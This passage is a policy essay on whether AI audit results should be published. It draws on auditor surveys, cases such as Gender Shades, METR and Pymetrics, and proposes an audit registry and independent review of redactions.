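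Inconsistent inspections were part of the trouble. In another study, inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, although training and peer review made them more consistent. AI auditors have fewer agreed rules than restaurant inspectors, so simple grades for AI systems would probably be even less reliable. This is another reason to publish the measurements and criteria instead.

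### What auditors want

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people working in or around AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. When they asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven provided some documentation and only four linked to any results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more.

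Some 82% of respondents thought the law should require disclosure of audit results, but they disagreed about how much, with 42% wanting the full code, methods and outcomes and 39% only the main metrics. In Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock explained that voluntary openness is not enough because a company that puts a lot of time and money into auditing can fall behind competitors that don't. Even some companies therefore want regulators to set the same rules for everyone.

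Auditors also had trouble getting companies to act. In the survey, 80% had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% had no commitment from the auditee to address problems within a set time. Of all respondents, 89% agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure.

The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures opinion and most respondents were not auditors. Many were researchers or advocates, who often rely on publicity in their own work. The 80% figure is more useful because it describes auditors' own experience. But an auditor who had one recommendation ignored in a long career would count toward it, and the survey can't show whether publication would have changed the outcome.

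The survey also shows that auditors with better access more often had to keep their results private. None of the companies' own auditors said they lacked necessary access to data or technical details, compared with 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of those without a contract. But auditors without a contract were generally free to publish, and half of them always did. These groups had only 11 to 16 members each, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern is plausible. Embedded evaluation could provide both access and openness if the contracts allow it.

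The auditors whom several respondents named as the best had all published at least one audit, so publishing doesn't seem to have damaged their reputations. But someone who does excellent work under a confidentiality agreement is unlikely to become famous for it, so the pattern may not mean that publishing made them better auditors.

### Testing the arguments for confidentiality

Companies may look less hard for faults if they expect to have to publish them. Some experts interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said this happened even without a duty to publish. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, said that some legal teams felt safer not knowing how much their models discriminated. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability".

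These accounts show that the fear is real, but they don't make a strong case for secrecy. The companies were avoiding private audits too, so a promise of confidentiality would not have reassured them much. They feared having a record that someone could use against them in court. A law that requires the audit deals with this more directly, because the company can no longer protect itself by choosing not to audit.

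An engineer may tell an auditor about a mistake only if the auditor promises not to reveal who said it. In aviation, pilots, controllers and others can report safety problems to NASA in confidence, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. An auditor could do the same before publishing findings. Hiding the source would be harder at an AI company where only three people worked on a particular model, but the auditor could often combine several interviews or confirm the problem from records.

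The argument about attackers is convincing for working exploits and unpatched faults, but it usually justifies only delaying publication or removing a few details. The *Gender Shades* researchers gave companies about seven weeks' private notice, using a procedure they adapted from cybersecurity. Attackers could not easily exploit the fault the researchers had found, and a dangerous flaw in a chatbot might need longer notice. The auditor can still announce that the flaw exists, unless even this would tell attackers where to look.

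Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, so that a developer can't train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that current arrangements do too little to keep evaluators' information private. Raji and Buolamwini had the same concern and did not share their set of photographs with companies before the second test. Publishing an auditor's methods in full can therefore make future audits worse. It would be better to publish a description and a few examples, and release the rest once the auditor has stopped using it.

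The risk of helping rivals depends on what the evidence contains. Cotra wants competitors to learn each other's safety methods, whereas Anthropic worries that they will learn how to speed up research. Both can be right, because one report may contain both kinds of information. A method for monitoring a model during training, for example, might also show a rival how to train a better one.

But auditors can often publish results without revealing how a product works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software in a way that protects the companies' models, and publishes how well each named product performed. The same approach could work for a hiring tool or a chatbot. It works less well when the auditor is examining the company's methods, as METR was in its November report.

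Early findings can also mislead people, particularly when they come from a small or unrepresentative test, and companies sometimes exploit this. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a testing method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address legal complaints about how Clearview had collected its photographs. Keeping results secret would prevent some misunderstandings, but the company could still describe them as it liked. As with HireVue, clearly stated limits and an auditor free to correct the company would protect readers better.

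Publication also costs money. *Outsider Oversight* cites an estimate that public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a small company selling one hiring tool might not. A one-page summary in a standard format would be more realistic for such a company than a long public report.

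### A registry of audit results

*Outsider Oversight* proposes a national registry to make it harder for companies to hide unfavourable audits. Every audit would end in a report, and the registry would make at least a summary available, either to everyone or to people who had been vetted. Regulators would learn the results directly. Researchers could look for faults common to many products, which would help them write standards. This has happened on a smaller scale with *Gender Shades*, whose results informed an industry standard for facial analysis.

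A registry would be particularly useful against selective publication. If a company commissioned five audits of a hiring tool and published only the best, readers would see one good result from an apparently independent auditor and not know about the other four. Letting a company retest a repair until it passes by chance creates the same problem, but selective publication is harder for outsiders to detect.

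However, the proposal registers only reports, so a company that didn't like the early results could end the contract before the auditor wrote one. It would be better to register each audit, with its scope and expected completion date, when the parties sign the contract. Medical researchers already register many clinical trials before they start, partly so that disappointing trials can't disappear unnoticed. An AI registry could then mark an audit as "stopped" or "overdue", and the auditor could explain why.

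Registering audits could discourage companies from commissioning voluntary ones, since a bad result would be harder to hide, so a registry would work best alongside a legal requirement to have them. California's new registry will list auditors but not their results, so it won't show which audits a company has kept private.

Companies might accept a registry more readily if they had time to fix faults before publication. *Outsider Oversight* cites the American regulator that inspects accountancy firms. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the regulator does not publish certain deficiencies if the firm corrects them within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to fix them quickly, and the regulator decides whether each fix is good enough.

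The rule would suit a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone, such as incomplete incident logs. But it would be unfair in the invented hiring case, where the company repaired its tool well within a year. The original impact ratio of 0.70 would never become public, and the women the tool had rejected would not learn that they might have a claim. If a fault has already affected people, a grace period should therefore delay its publication but not cancel it.

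### Credibility that nobody has earned

Selective publication can also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. When METR did early work with OpenAI and Anthropic under confidentiality agreements, some people came to believe that it was overseeing the companies and would warn the public about anything alarming. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight.

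The companies benefited from this misunderstanding whether or not they encouraged it. When a respected evaluator works with a company and publishes nothing alarming, people may assume it found nothing alarming. METR deserves credit for correcting the record, but it could do so only because it was free to describe the arrangement.

Publishing an audit doesn't always prevent these disputes. The hiring company Pymetrics described its audit by university researchers as a "third-party audit", and many researchers objected in an open letter. They pointed out that Pymetrics had funded the study and that several of its employees had co-written the paper. But the published paper did give critics something specific to examine.

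### Facts and the distribution of risk

People on both sides of this disagreement often make confident claims with very little data, and better evidence could settle some of it. Researchers could compare how often companies repair published and unpublished faults of similar severity, if auditors or regulators gave them confidential access to both. They could also ask auditors whether employees become less candid after a company agrees to publication. An independent expert could read the redacted passages and judge what a competitor might learn from them.

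Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because publication and secrecy harm different people. The table gives three examples.

| Information | Who may suffer if the auditor publishes it | Who may suffer if the auditor withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards | People whom criminals could harm by using them | Users of other chatbots with the same flaw, if their developers never hear of it |
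| The hiring tool's first impact ratio of 0.70 | The company, through lawsuits or lost customers | Women whom the tool rejected, and applicants to other employers using similar tools |
| Evidence about how fast a developer's research is accelerating | The developer, and the public if rivals also speed up | Legislators and citizens who have to decide whether to act |

The prompts are the easiest case because the company and the public both want to keep them away from criminals, and the auditor can tell other developers privately. With the hiring tool, secrecy protects the company but harms the applicants. A study might show that publication would cost the company $2 million in settlements, but it couldn't show that the women should bear the loss instead.

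Deciding whether to publish evidence about research speed is harder, because publication might harm the public as well as the company. Someone who fears an AI race may want the evidence kept secret, while someone who fears that legislators will act too late may want it published. They could agree on how likely each outcome is and still disagree about whether publishing or withholding the evidence would be the worse mistake.

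Companies usually make the final decision about such evidence, although they suffer much of the harm from publication and only part of the harm from secrecy. Even an honest executive may therefore give too much weight to a possible leak and too little to a fault that harms somebody else. Cotra's outside scientists have different incentives, but they may underestimate commercial harm because they won't lose their jobs if a company fails. It seems fairest to let the company argue for a redaction and have someone without a financial interest decide, after hearing from people who could be harmed if the information stays secret.
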